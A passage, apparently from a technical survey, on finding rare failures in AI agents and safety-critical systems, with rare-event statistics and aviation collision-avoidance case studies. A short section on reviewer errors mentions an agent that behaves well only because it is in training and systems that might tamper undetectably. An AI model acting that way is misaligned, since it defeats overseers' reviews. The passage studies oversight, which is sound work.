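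None of these results requires anyone to find the danger in advance, or to supply a danger score, a disturbance model or a definition of the failure event. The agent never observes μ, and it asks because a state is unfamiliar, whether or not the state is dangerous. It therefore behaves the same way for every μ that satisfies local generalization, and the bounds hold for all of them.

Asking for help in unfamiliar states depends on measuring unfamiliarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem, and on a mentor who is safe and can answer in time. In Christiano's setting, nobody can answer in time. The distance between states must also reflect the differences that matter. A controller that measures only the walk's position would treat a marker with a stuck sensor as an ordinary marker at 1, and would not ask for help.

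### Errors of the judge

The proofs assume that the mentor always answers according to a fixed policy. Real reviewers make mistakes, and some of these come from the material they judge. In the racing game, ReQueST's queries were incomprehensible until Reddy and colleagues made each one start from a recorded state and follow the learned model closely. Rahtz's contractors saw apples flicker in and out of view and scenes dissolve into patches of colour. Their instructions were to score a clip zero if it was too blurry to follow, the same score as for a view with no apple. A dangerous state that the simulator draws badly would therefore count as harmless. A separate "can't tell" answer would keep such clips out of the training data.

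Reviewers also get bored. Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous, and some contractors spent whole trajectories standing idle or moving in a straight line. To find bad labels, the researchers trained a small network on all the labels, checked the clips where its predictions disagreed most with the label, corrected the mistakes, and repeated the process. This finds careless mistakes but would probably miss an error that the reviewer makes every time. Expertise doesn't fully prevent errors either, since two of the paper's own authors mislabelled the *Road Runner* frames.

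When catastrophes are rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of safe runs and recognises 90% of catastrophes. In ordinary runs of the walk, the reviewer would raise more than 10,000 false alarms for every catastrophe. If half the runs supplied by a search were catastrophic, the reviewer would raise only one false alarm for every 90 correct ones.

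The search does not lower the reviewer's 10% miss rate for catastrophes. If the misses are independent, showing the reviewer three examples of each failure mode lowers the chance of missing the mode entirely to 0.1%. But if the action looks harmless to a person, the misses won't be independent. The reviewer will pass all three examples, and a second reviewer may too.

This is why Christiano wants people and AI systems to judge powerful agents together. The team needs to be more competent than the agent and to have a solution to what he calls the informed oversight problem, which is roughly the problem of knowing enough about how the agent chose an action to evaluate that action. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems might tamper in ways that no person can recognise. Reddy and colleagues add the difficulty of judging tasks whose results take a long time to appear, such as a sequence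 of drug treatments.

The proposal seems right about what the judge must be able to do, but it moves part of the difficulty to the AI systems on the team, which have to be reliable in the cases where nobody can easily check them. If they resemble the agent, they may also miss the same things it does.

### What a verdict can change

If people judge a state catastrophic, the designers can retrain the agent, block the action that leads there or narrow the conditions in which the agent operates. Retraining is the most general remedy because the agent may also learn to avoid similar states. But it may later forget what it learned, as the *Pong* agents did, so the designers should keep old catastrophes in the training data and test the agent on them again after each update.

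Correct verdicts do not guarantee a safe agent either. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Ziegler argues that a system could receive a perfect training signal, behave perfectly throughout training and still fail afterwards. An agent that behaves well only because it is in training would pass every review of its training runs.

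A block does not depend on what the agent has learned, but it covers only the states that the Blocker recognises. An agent that gains from the forbidden result will tend to find states the Blocker misses. A cruder option is to narrow the operating range, as when a developer who can't fix a car's failures in fog forbids driving in fog. This makes the car less useful, and the car still has to detect fog reliably and stop safely if it meets fog on the way.

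Any of these can remove the example the reviewer saw but leave most of its failure mode in place. On the walk, a fix that prevents only the straight climb from 1 to 20 removes less than 0.1% of the probability of failing by climbing. An automatic stop at 19 prevents every climb to 20, including those no reviewer has seen, but it does nothing about the stuck sensor.

To check a repair, the tester can set aside some failures of the same mode before work on the repair begins, then replay their disturbances against the repaired system. If 300 of these failures are independent draws from the failure distribution within that mode, and the repaired system survives all 300 disturbances, then by the rule of three at most 1% of the mode's old probability remains, with 95% confidence. The replay can't detect disturbances that were harmless before the repair but now cause a failure.

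## What the searches guarantee and how many runs that takes

Replaying old disturbances tests a repair against a failure mode the overseer already knows. Claims about unknown failures depend on what the search covered, which testers measure in three ways.

| Coverage of | Measured against | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | P, which is unknown | Plain Monte Carlo, splitting, importance sampling, neural bridge sampling |
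| Failure modes | The number of modes, also unknown | Stress testing with a reward for new kinds of failure, sorting failures into categories |
| Scenario space | The range of inputs that the tester chose | Grids, mapping the boundary of failure, spreading tests apart |

Adaptive stress testing in its original form looks for a single failure, so it addresses none of the three. A percentage is easiest to compute for scenario space, because the tester knows the total in advance. Computing one for failure probability requires a large reference set, like the one Delecki and colleagues collected for their lunar lander.

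### A coverage of 84%

Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, reports 84% coverage of safety-critical scenarios for Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The scenarios form a grid of 60,480 combinations of four inputs: the speeds of Apollo's car and the car in front, the gap between them, and how hard the front car brakes. A scenario is safety-critical if the time to collision falls to two seconds or less. The 84% is the share of the search's 11,000 tests that were safety-critical, so it doesn't measure how much of the grid's safety-critical set the search tested.

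Zhou also gives coverage by category, such as 96.83% of crash scenarios. The total for each category seems to come from the whole grid, in which case the search tested about 82% of all safety-critical scenarios on it. The stated formula instead defines each total as everything that this search and three competing ones found, which would leave out any crash that all four missed. But the published percentages imply totals that add up to about 60,500 scenarios, which is almost exactly the size of the grid and far more than four searches of 11,000 tests could reach.

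Even so, this coverage applies only to one small grid. Every scenario on it takes place on a dry, straight, six-lane road in clear daylight, with no traffic signals and nothing blocking the view. The grid came from a database of 143 real crashes between cars. If these road and weather conditions occurred independently, only about 3% of the crashes would have had all of them. The coverage figure also gives every scenario equal weight, however likely it is, so it can't be converted into a share of failure probability.

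### Guarantees for a finite number of runs

An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over endless repetitions is correct. Importance sampling is unbiased as long as the support of the proposal "contains the failure domain" (*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, 2025). This condition is easy to meet, since a bell curve gives every value some probability, however small. An unbiased estimator doesn't guarantee that any single estimate will be close to the correct value.

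Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that when the logarithms of the failing runs' weights stay close to their average, a single estimate needs roughly e^D runs, and with far fewer it will usually be too low. D is the divergence between the failure distribution and the proposal, which the cross-entropy method also minimises. For plain Monte Carlo on the walk, e^D is 1/P, or about a million runs. With the odds swapped, it is two. These are orders of magnitude, and reducing the error to 10% takes about a hundred times as many runs in both cases. But nobody can compute D without knowing the failure distribution.

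Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that the adaptive version of splitting is unbiased for any danger score and any number of trajectories. The theorem depends on details of the program, such as how it handles tied trajectories and at which step it cuts a copied trajectory. They also ran two versions that got such details slightly wrong, and one estimated a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ as 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times too low. As with importance sampling, even with the correct version there is no guarantee about the error of a single search.

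The tree search used in adaptive stress testing has a weaker guarantee. On a finite tree, the standard algorithm eventually settles on the best branch, but this can take very long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) shows that, in the worst case, the reward lost by trying inferior branches grows as a tower of nested exponentials, with one fewer exponential than the tree has levels. For four levels the tower is about 3.8 million, and for five it has 1.7 million digits. This happens when every step towards the best outcome at first looks worse than the alternative. The stress-testing version also keeps adding new random seeds, so its tree isn't finite and the convergence result doesn't apply directly. After a finite search, the tester can be sure only of the failures found. If disturbances are discrete, the probability of any one of those failures is a lower bound on P.

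The theorem for neural bridge sampling gives an error as well as a cost. If the method takes K steps from the disturbance model to the failure distribution, with N samples at each, Sinha and colleagues bound the mean-square error, as a fraction of P², by

2·K·B/N,

where B is at least 1 and grows as neighbouring distributions overlap less. With a failure as rare as the walk's and steps that each keep 30% of the probability, K is 11. If B is 2 and N is 1,000, the typical error is at most 21%. With five Markov chain moves per sample at each step, this takes 78,000 simulator calls.

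The bound assumes that N is large and that the chains run long enough for their starting points to stop mattering. A chain that never leaves one failure mode breaks the second assumption, and a finite run can't show that the assumption holds. On the hill car, whose failure region is very irregular, a version of the method without the neural network had a typical error of 62%, compared with 49% for plain Monte Carlo.

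### Two failure modes, one missed

Suppose a system fails if a crosswind exceeds 4.75 standard deviations to the left or right. If the wind follows a normal distribution, failure in each direction has probability 10⁻⁶, so the true failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who knows only about failures to the right draws winds from a bell curve centred on +4.75. About half of the runs fail, all of them to the right. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with a reported standard error of 2.3%.

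This proposal can produce a failure to the left, so the estimator is unbiased, but it does so only once in 10²¹ runs. That run would have a weight of at least 5 × 10¹⁴ and would raise the estimate to more than 50 billion. A probability cannot exceed 1, but the average over all possible runs is correct only because it includes estimates like this one.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general form of this example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. After a modest number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability of the known mode with a small reported error. The number of runs needed for this grows only slowly as failures get rarer. They warn that the cross-entropy method and splitting can go wrong in the same way on a black-box system. Choi and Glynn (2025) write in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*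 that importance sampling with a poor proposal and too few runs generally estimates the probability of some smaller event inside the failure event.

A small reported error is therefore necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that if a tester stops once the estimated variance falls below a fixed tolerance, there is a number of runs by which the test will very probably have been passed, whatever the problem. Since some problems need far more runs than others, such a test can't be reliable. (The theorem is mainly of conceptual interest. For a tolerance of 0.1, its limit on the number of runs is about 10³⁰³.)

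As an alternative, they suggest accepting the estimate only if the heaviest run carries, on average, less than about 1% of the total weight. This check can detect a proposal that is slightly wrong everywhere, but the estimate in the crosswind example passes because its heaviest run has only about 0.12% of the weight. They give a similar counterexample, in which half of the target distribution's probability is on one point that the proposal hardly ever draws.

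Splitting can also miss a mode. Bréhier and colleagues show this with a simulated particle that crosses from one valley to another through an upper or a lower channel. They ran two million searches of 100 trajectories each, using horizontal position as the danger score. In about 99% of the searches, either every trajectory that crossed used the lower channel or a few used each channel, and the estimate averaged around 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In about one search in 1,250, every trajectory that crossed used the upper channel, and the estimate averaged 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. These searches contributed about three-quarters of the overall mean. A team that ran 100 searches would have an 8% chance of seeing at least one of them. If it saw none, it would report about a third of the true probability.

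When the score was instead distance from the starting valley, about half of the searches went through each channel, and the estimates were similar. Splitting is unbiased for any score, so estimates from different scores must converge as searches are added, and if they disagree, the tester needs more searches. In the hardest version of the problem, the confidence intervals for three scores still didn't overlap after six million searches. Agreement is weaker evidence, because several scores can miss the same failure. For example, any score based on the walk's position would miss the stuck sensor.

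*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai and Huang, 2021) argues that a proposal can leave out the less important modes and still estimate P accurately. Suppose the system tolerates a wind 20% stronger from one side than from the other. The less likely mode then has probability 6 × 10⁻⁹, and leaving it out makes the estimate 0.6% too low, well within the reported error. But the variance of a single run is about 10²¹ times P², compared with about 10⁶ times P² for plain Monte Carlo, so a tester who judged by variance would reject a proposal that almost always gives an accurate estimate. Finding every mode can also take enormous effort when there are many inputs. This is a good argument about estimating P, but an overseer still wants to know about a rare mode if it would be much more harmful than the others.

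### Capping the weights

Suppose the tester now uses a defensive mixture that draws 10% of the runs from p. The weight becomes

w(x) = p(x)/(0.9·q(x) + 0.1·p(x)),

which can never exceed 10. In the crosswind example, a run now fails to the left with probability 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or once in ten million runs. Of every 1,000 samples of 10,000 runs, 999 contain no such failure and give about 10⁻⁶ as before. The other one gives about 10⁻³, which is 500 times too high. Bringing the error down to 10% takes about 250 million runs, five times as many as plain Monte Carlo.

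The mixture therefore does little to find the missed mode, but it limits how many extra runs the tester might need. If a share λ of the runs comes from p, the tester needs at most about 1/λ times as many runs as with plain Monte Carlo, while without the mixture that multiple has no upper limit.

Capped weights also make it possible to give an upper bound on P that holds after a finite number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* does this for sets of starting states that a simplified model has declared safe. With N runs, it proves with confidence 1 − β that

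P ≤ Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the importance-sampling estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. The runs must be independent draws from a proposal that the tester has already fixed, so runs used to find the dangerous region don't count.

For 10,000 runs in the crosswind example with a 10% mixture, the 95% bound is about 0.0086. This is about 4,300 times the true failure probability, but the bound is valid even though the sample missed half of that probability. Nearly all of the bound comes from the last term, which allows for heavy runs that the sample may not contain. The tester would need nearly ten million runs to get the bound below 10⁻⁵. 300,000 plain runs without a failure would support the same claim, but a system with a much higher failure rate would be unlikely to produce that result.

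The method does better when failures are common. In a test on a quadrotor with a failure probability of about 1.37%, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain Monte Carlo. The other test, on adaptive cruise control, had a failure probability of 0.85%. Neither test shows an advantage for failures as rare as one in a million.

Arief and colleagues get a much tighter bound by assuming that if a scenario fails, every scenario at least as extreme in all inputs fails too. Any safe run then proves that all milder scenarios are safe. A neural network learns a boundary that excludes only scenarios proved safe, so the remaining region contains every failure. Importance sampling on that region gives an upper bound on P. If the network is poor, the bound is loose but still valid.

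If we apply the assumption to each direction of the crosswind separately, two safe runs are enough. If the system survives winds of +4.7 and −4.7 standard deviations, P is at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. This bound depends on the assumption, which is false for the drone controller with the wrong sign. That controller does not respond to a displacement that is equal in both directions, but it corrects a larger displacement in just one of them.

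### What an empty search supports

Suppose a system fails in one scenario out of every million and, as far as the tester knows, every scenario is equally likely to be one of the failures. Whichever scenario the tester tries next then has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so no search can do better than plain Monte Carlo on average. A search is faster only if failures are related to something it can use, such as a danger score, a weaker agent's failures or the outcomes of similar scenarios. If a search finds nothing, either failures are very rare or they aren't related in the way the search relies on.

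In practice, searches that found nothing have often missed real failures. In Koren and Kochenderfer's comparison, tree search found no collision at 11 of 32 starting points, while neural adversaries trained separately for each point failed to find one at only two. Tree search therefore missed a collision at nine or more of those 11 points.

If a search finds no failures and n of its runs came from the disturbance model, the failure probability is below 3/n with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. For n runs from a defensive mixture in which the disturbance model has share λ, the limit is 3/(λn). The same limits apply to unknown failures alone if the tester lists the known failure modes beforehand. For example, if 10,000 runs with a 10% mixture produce no failure outside that list, then with 95% confidence the unlisted modes together have a probability of at most 0.3%.

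A search that finds nothing can also be evidence against a particular kind of failure if the tester knows how often the search would have found it. The tester can measure this by planting faults of that kind in copies of the system and running the search on each. Suppose the search finds 80% of the planted faults, and the tester thinks there is an even chance that the real system has such a fault. If the search finds nothing in the real system, that chance falls to about 17%. This evidence applies mainly to faults that resemble the planted ones.

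### Errors in the disturbance model

These guarantees apply to the simulator and its disturbance model, and none of them bounds how much the simulator differs from the real world. Sinha and colleagues warn that this difference could lead to overconfidence in the system.

The error can be very large because rare failures depend on the tail of the disturbance model, where engineers have the least data. Suppose the crosswind actually follows a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same mean and standard deviation as the normal distribution. The table shows how often the wind in one direction exceeds a given strength.

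| Strength, in standard deviations | Normal distribution | Student t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.59% |
| 4.75 | 0.0001% | 0.083% |

A hundred recorded winds would hardly distinguish the two models, but the failure probability is about 830 times as high under the second. Even if the distribution is normal, underestimating the standard deviation by a sixth makes the failure probability about 37 times too low. A better search would not reveal either error, because it would only estimate the wrong probability more precisely.

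The catastrophe rate in the walk is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed probability of moving up. If the true probability is 0.35 instead of 1/3, catastrophes are 3.8 times as common. An engineer would need about 3,200 recorded moves to separate these two values by two standard errors.

A simulator can be wrong about the system as well as its environment. In the cruise-control test in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, the candidate set of safe starting states came from a formula that assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated cars braked at only 3. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 150 metres to stop instead of 56, and 0.85% of the starts in the set ended in a collision. The statistical test caught this error because the more realistic simulator included the weaker brakes, but it would have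 missed an error shared by the formula and the simulator.

Testers can at least measure how sensitive a result is to the disturbance model p. After importance sampling, they can recompute every weight with a different model without running the simulator again. Using the failing runs from the walk with swapped odds, they would find that P rises from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ if the up-probability is 0.35. This works only if the proposal also covers the failures that matter under the new model. Sinha and colleagues mention a more cautious approach, which reports the highest failure probability over a set of plausible disturbance models. They also suggest monitoring the deployed system for conditions that the model didn't include. Neither helps with a cause that nobody thought to put in the simulator, such as the stuck sensor, until it occurs.

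### What the walk costs, and what the table leaves out

The table compares four methods on the walk. The first three estimate P to within about 10%. The fourth, a very simple search for the most likely path, saves the marker's highest position, draws one move from there, and returns to that position if the move was down. Each of the nineteen steps up takes three tries on average, so the search takes an average of 57 moves. If the simulator can't restore a saved state and has to replay the path for each try, the average is 570.

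| Method | Simulated moves | Result | If a sensor can stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 315,000,000 | Estimate of P | Finds about 500 such failures |
| Splitting, a level at every integer | 530,000 | Estimate of P | Misses them in 99 searches out of 100 |
| Importance sampling, odds swapped | 2,700 | Estimate of P | Misses them in 1,999 searches out of 2,000 |
| Search for the most likely path | 57 | One failure, with probability 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Almost always misses them |

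The methods that need fewer runs rely more on knowing how the system fails. Splitting needs a score that ranks the states well, and the path search works only because failure always comes from moving up. Each is also more likely than the method above it to miss a failure that happens in an unexpected way.

Tuning these methods takes additional runs. The figure for importance sampling applies only if the tester already knows the right odds. Finding them with three rounds of the cross-entropy method, at 1,000 runs each, would take about 48,000 moves, or 18 times as many as the estimate itself. For splitting, the tester has to choose levels, and adaptive stress testing requires a failure bonus and a network that trains reliably. Few published comparisons count the trial runs used to make these choices.

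The number of inputs can matter even more. If the inputs are independent, the divergence D in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result adds up across them. If each input adds 0.1, the tester needs about three runs for ten inputs, about 22,000 for a hundred, and about 10⁴³ for a thousand. A proposal for a long simulated drive with fresh sensor noise at every step therefore has to be almost exactly right at each one.

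Searches also fail. If each search has a 20% chance of finding a particular failure mode, a tester needs 14 independent searches for a 95% chance of finding it. An average over successful searches leaves out the effort spent on failed ones, and a tester can't know in advance when to give up.

Before running any searches, someone has to build the simulator and the disturbance model. For ReQueST, contractors spent 160 hours exploring a small arena just to collect the simulator's training data. A team that already has a good simulator can skip this step, but for a new kind of system it may take more work than any other.

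As a simple safeguard, the tester can run plain Monte Carlo alongside the search, with an equal share of the computing time. This at most doubles the computing time the search needs. If the search is slower than plain Monte Carlo, as splitting was on the hill car, the tester still gets the plain Monte Carlo result in at most twice the time it would have taken alone.

The plain runs can also reveal a failure mode that the search missed. On the walk, splitting needs 530,000 moves, enough for about 177,000 plain runs, which have a 59% chance of including a failure from the stuck sensor. A single failure among them would not prove that the splitting estimate of one in a million is wrong, because there would be a 16% chance of seeing at least one even at that rate. But a reviewer who looked at the trajectory would see the marker jump from 1 to 20, which did not happen in any trajectory from the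 splitting search. Importance sampling needs only 2,700 moves, enough for 900 plain runs, which have a 0.4% chance of catching the fault. When a search needs so few moves, the tester should use many of the moves it saves for additional plain runs.

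## The record in aviation

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing while helping to validate ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was building for airliners. ACAS X was meant to replace TCAS, the system that large transport aircraft must carry in the United States and many other countries. TCAS had worked well, but studies predicted that it would issue far more unnecessary alerts as air traffic grew.

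Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed if a collision threatens. A typical instruction, issued 20 to 40 seconds before the possible collision, is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The system can later strengthen or reverse the instruction. The computers on different aircraft exchange messages to avoid sending both pilots the same way. According to Lipkis and Agogino, ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table, which engineers compute in advance by treating an encounter as a decision problem with incomplete information.

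The failure event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. No system can prevent every one, because pilots take time to react and warning them earlier would cause many more false alarms.

### Searching one encounter at a time

Lee and colleagues put a compiled prototype of ACAS X on each aircraft in a simulator. They drew starting positions, speeds and headings from an encounter model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar data from all of US airspace, choosing ones likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. The same model supplied the disturbances, which were the pilots' own turns, climbs and changes of speed. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed every instruction, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. Until a pilot responded, the search could still steer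 the aircraft up or down.

The tree search ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starts and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the starts. For encounters between three aircraft, Lee and colleagues spaced the aircraft evenly on a circle, all heading for the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. The search ran 1,000 simulations per start and found a near mid-air collision from 25 of 100 starts. Because the search steers towards failure, neither figure is a failure probability. The two tests also used different starts and different numbers of simulations, so comparing them doesn't show that a third aircraft makes failure more likely.

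Plain Monte Carlo found no near mid-air collisions in the same computing time, but large-scale simulation without a search had already produced many. The table gives results that Lincoln Laboratory presented to RTCA, the US body that sets technical standards for aviation.

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per encounter, 6.0 million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model | 0.00022 | 0.00017 |
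| Same, second set of 75 million encounters | 0.00044 | 0.00036 |
| Same, third set of 100,000 encounters | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Alerts in 293,101 encounters | 252,656 | 121,267 |
| Reversed instructions in those encounters | 1,029 | 556 |

The two-aircraft search used 200,000 simulations. At the ACAS X rate in the first row of the table, that many simulations would contain about 35 near mid-air collisions. The comparison is rough because the table describes a later version of the software, but it suggests that plain Monte Carlo did badly in the timed test partly because all its runs began from the same 100 encounters. If most of the risk lies in a small share of encounters, a sample of 100 may well include none of the risky ones. Plain Monte Carlo can find near mid-air collisions by trying millions of different encounters. The search is better when an engineer wants to know how one particular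 encounter could go wrong.

### What the reviewers did with the failures

Lee and colleagues sorted the two-aircraft failures by hand into four main kinds.

| What happens | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|
| The aircraft cross in altitude before a pilot responds, so that an aircraft told to climb starts from below the other | Timing was crucial, usually along with other factors |
| One aircraft turns fast, which leaves less time before the closest approach, while the other descends fast | The combination is very unlikely in operation |
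| A pilot first manoeuvres against the instruction, then obeys it | Very rare, and ACAS X resolves most such cases |
| An aircraft in level flight suddenly climbs or descends towards the other as they are about to pass | Extremely rare, and too late for the system to help |

Few of the failures had a single cause. In one, an aircraft made two vertical manoeuvres before ACAS X gave it a first instruction. Both aircraft also turned towards each other, and they crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond. ACAS X then reversed its instruction, but the pilot's next delay left too little time for the reversal to work.

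If a search for the most likely failure returns many implausible ones, either it has missed likelier failures or the disturbance model makes odd behaviour too likely. Lee and colleagues give a reason to suspect the model for failures that involve sudden manoeuvres. The simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that real systems give pilots before issuing instructions. A warned pilot is less likely to swerve towards the other aircraft, so the reviewers considered these failures even rarer than the model predicted.

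Reviewers can be wrong about what is implausible, as Cruise's staff were when they called a scenario an "insane hypothetical". For collision avoidance, reviewers could check recorded flights to see how often pilots manoeuvre against an instruction. A developer could also make the system intervene earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then alert more often in the many encounters that would have ended safely anyway.

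The most important of the three-aircraft failures came from the messages that aircraft exchange in pairs to settle which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft between two others may receive conflicting messages from them. Normally it stays level while the others go above and below it. In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so they followed the same vertical speed and closed on each other without separating in altitude.

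When Lee and colleagues described this to the ACAS X developers, they learned that the ACAS X and TCAS teams already knew about the problem and were working on it. The search had therefore rediscovered a real failure mode without any prior information about it, much as it might find a deliberately planted fault. This is some evidence that it could find other faults of the same kind. The search also produced complete encounters that the developers could replay from the random seeds.

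The underlying difficulty of handling several aircraft at once would have remained even if this problem had been fixed. Picard (2025) still lists the restriction to a single intruder as a significant limitation of ACAS X, because the system's advice is calculated for one-to-one encounters.

### ACAS X against TCAS

In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same random seeds to find encounters in which only ACAS X failed. They penalised paths in which a pilot accelerated hard against an instruction, because the developers already knew about that failure and wanted to see others. Such a penalty saves reviewers time but can hide a new fault that appears only during such a manoeuvre.

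The search covered 2,700 starts, with 3,000 simulations for each, and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each start. Each start took three hours on one processor, so the whole search took 8,100 processor-hours, or about 11 months of computing on one processor. Of the 27,000 paths kept, 28 contained a near mid-air collision while ACAS X was in use. A second search with the same settings found 39 cases where TCAS failed and ACAS X did not.

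Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures than ACAS X, since plain Monte Carlo also favours ACAS X. But several paths from the same start are probably variations on one failure. The 28 ACAS X paths came from 10 starts and the 39 TCAS paths from 22. If the two searches were equally likely to succeed, chance would produce a split of starts at least this uneven about 5% of the time. The counts also measure how easily the search finds failures rather than how often they happen. Lincoln Laboratory's simulations are much better evidence about frequency.

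The individual failures are more informative, because they show how the two designs differ. In one encounter, two aircraft flew towards each other vertically at more than 70 feet per second each. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could. It then strengthened an instruction in the original direction, which brought them back together. TCAS gave no instructions in the same encounter, and the aircraft passed safely. In two other examples, TCAS resolved the conflict because it gave its instructions earlier. ACAS X halves the number of alerts partly by waiting longer, and in some of the encounters the search found, it waited too long.

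The TCAS failures often involved a badly timed reversal. In one, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude and crossed in altitude just as TCAS gave its first instructions, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and following the reversed instructions made them cross a third time. ACAS X avoided this by giving its instructions slightly earlier and not changing them, probably because it tracks the other aircraft better. Both systems receive the other aircraft's altitude only in 25-foot steps and must estimate its vertical speed from them.

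The reviewers judged that every encounter in which only ACAS X failed would be rare in operation. For one of them, they couldn't tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. Here too, the search relied on the assumption that the start was realistic, and a person had to question it.

### Why the path densities are not probabilities

Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each example. For the three in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, the densities are 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. None of these is the chance of a near mid-air collision. To get a probability, the tester would have to add up the density over all the similar paths that also fail, which this search doesn't do. Lipkis and Agogino at NASA call the density "not a meaningful quantity in either absolute or relative terms".

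Even an ordinary flight can have a tiny probability density. Suppose an aircraft meets one gust per second for 50 seconds, and gust strength follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the most likely flight, every gust has zero strength, and the flight's density is 0.399⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. That is lower than the density of any of the three near mid-air collisions.

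Lee and colleagues treat the density as an "unnormalized measure" of likelihood and use it to compare failures. The comparison is sound only if the paths contain draws of the same random variables. But their failures happen anywhere from 36 to 50 seconds into the encounter, and the pilots' vertical manoeuvres stop being random while they follow an instruction. A change of units would therefore multiply the densities of two failures by different factors, and could reverse which one ranks as more likely. Because the learner's reward adds up the logarithms of these densities, a change of units could also switch the search from favouring early failures to favouring late ones.

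### Collision avoidance for small drones

The FAA is also developing ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X that has to keep small drones apart when they fly beyond their operators' sight. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype for near mid-air collisions, defined for aircraft this small as coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They replaced the tree search with a neural adversary, which performed significantly better, and sorted the failures it found into broad categories.

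In Lipkis and Agogino's setup, the adversary controls each drone's turns, vertical speed and forward acceleration, while the drones obey the system's instructions after a one-second delay. The trained adversary caused a failure in 97% of runs. The search on the airliner system succeeded from 18% of starts, but this difference doesn't mean that the drone system is worse. The simulated drones can accelerate at up to 0.5 g, which gives an adversary much more freedom to fly them into each other. A search that succeeds this often is useful for collecting examples, but a reviewer still has to decide which of them might occur in a real flight.

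Lipkis and colleagues wanted to give the ACAS sXu developers tools for testing their software as they changed it, and also had independent testing in mind. Testers usually make rare failures occur more often in tests by setting up scenarios where they already expect trouble. This speeds up the search, but it also means that the testers share the developers' assumptions about what can go wrong. An adversary that starts only from a simulator and a definition of failure depends less on those assumptions, although people still choose the disturbances it may use.

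### A fault in flight planning software

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* tested a commercial flight management system that was still in development. A flight management system turns a list of waypoints into a path that the autopilot can fly. The part under test predicts this path, including the curved turns between straight segments. A failure is an inconsistent turn, in which the length of the curve differs from its radius times its angle by more than a set tolerance.

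The developers had been looking for such failures by running through the routes in a navigation database. The test compared this with three methods that generated their own 12-waypoint flight plans between San Francisco and Los Angeles, with random winds. Every method had 5,000 runs.

| Method | Failures | Run in which the first failure occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | – |
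| Plain Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

Plain Monte Carlo produced one of these failures in every thousand runs, so they were not rare. Adaptive stress testing found its first failure earliest, but this is weak evidence that it finds failures sooner, because each method ran only once and the tree search behaves much like plain Monte Carlo at first. After about 500 runs, the search began to repeat and refine the failures it had found. Many of its 4,394 failures are probably almost identical, so the total is a poor guide to the number of faults in the software.

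The cross-entropy method did poorly even though it had a head start. The testers suspected that short distances between waypoints caused trouble, so its first proposal placed them about one nautical mile apart instead of fifty. The method then converged on a region with few failures.

Many failures came from flight plans that contained the same waypoint twice in a row. A developer could catch these by rejecting duplicates. Adaptive stress testing also found failures that this check would miss, in which the two waypoints were close together but not identical. No other method found any of these. In one example, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued about three nautical miles past its intended end.

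The testers passed the failures to the system's engineers to correct before deployment. The testers could not say how serious the failures were, because they had tested only the path predictor. Measuring severity would require running each flight plan through the complete system, with the autopilot and a simulated aircraft. None of the 5,000 routes from the database produced a failure, which suggests that published routes seldom cause the problem. By the rule of three, the failure rate on such routes is below 0.06% with 95% confidence.

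### Estimates of collision risk

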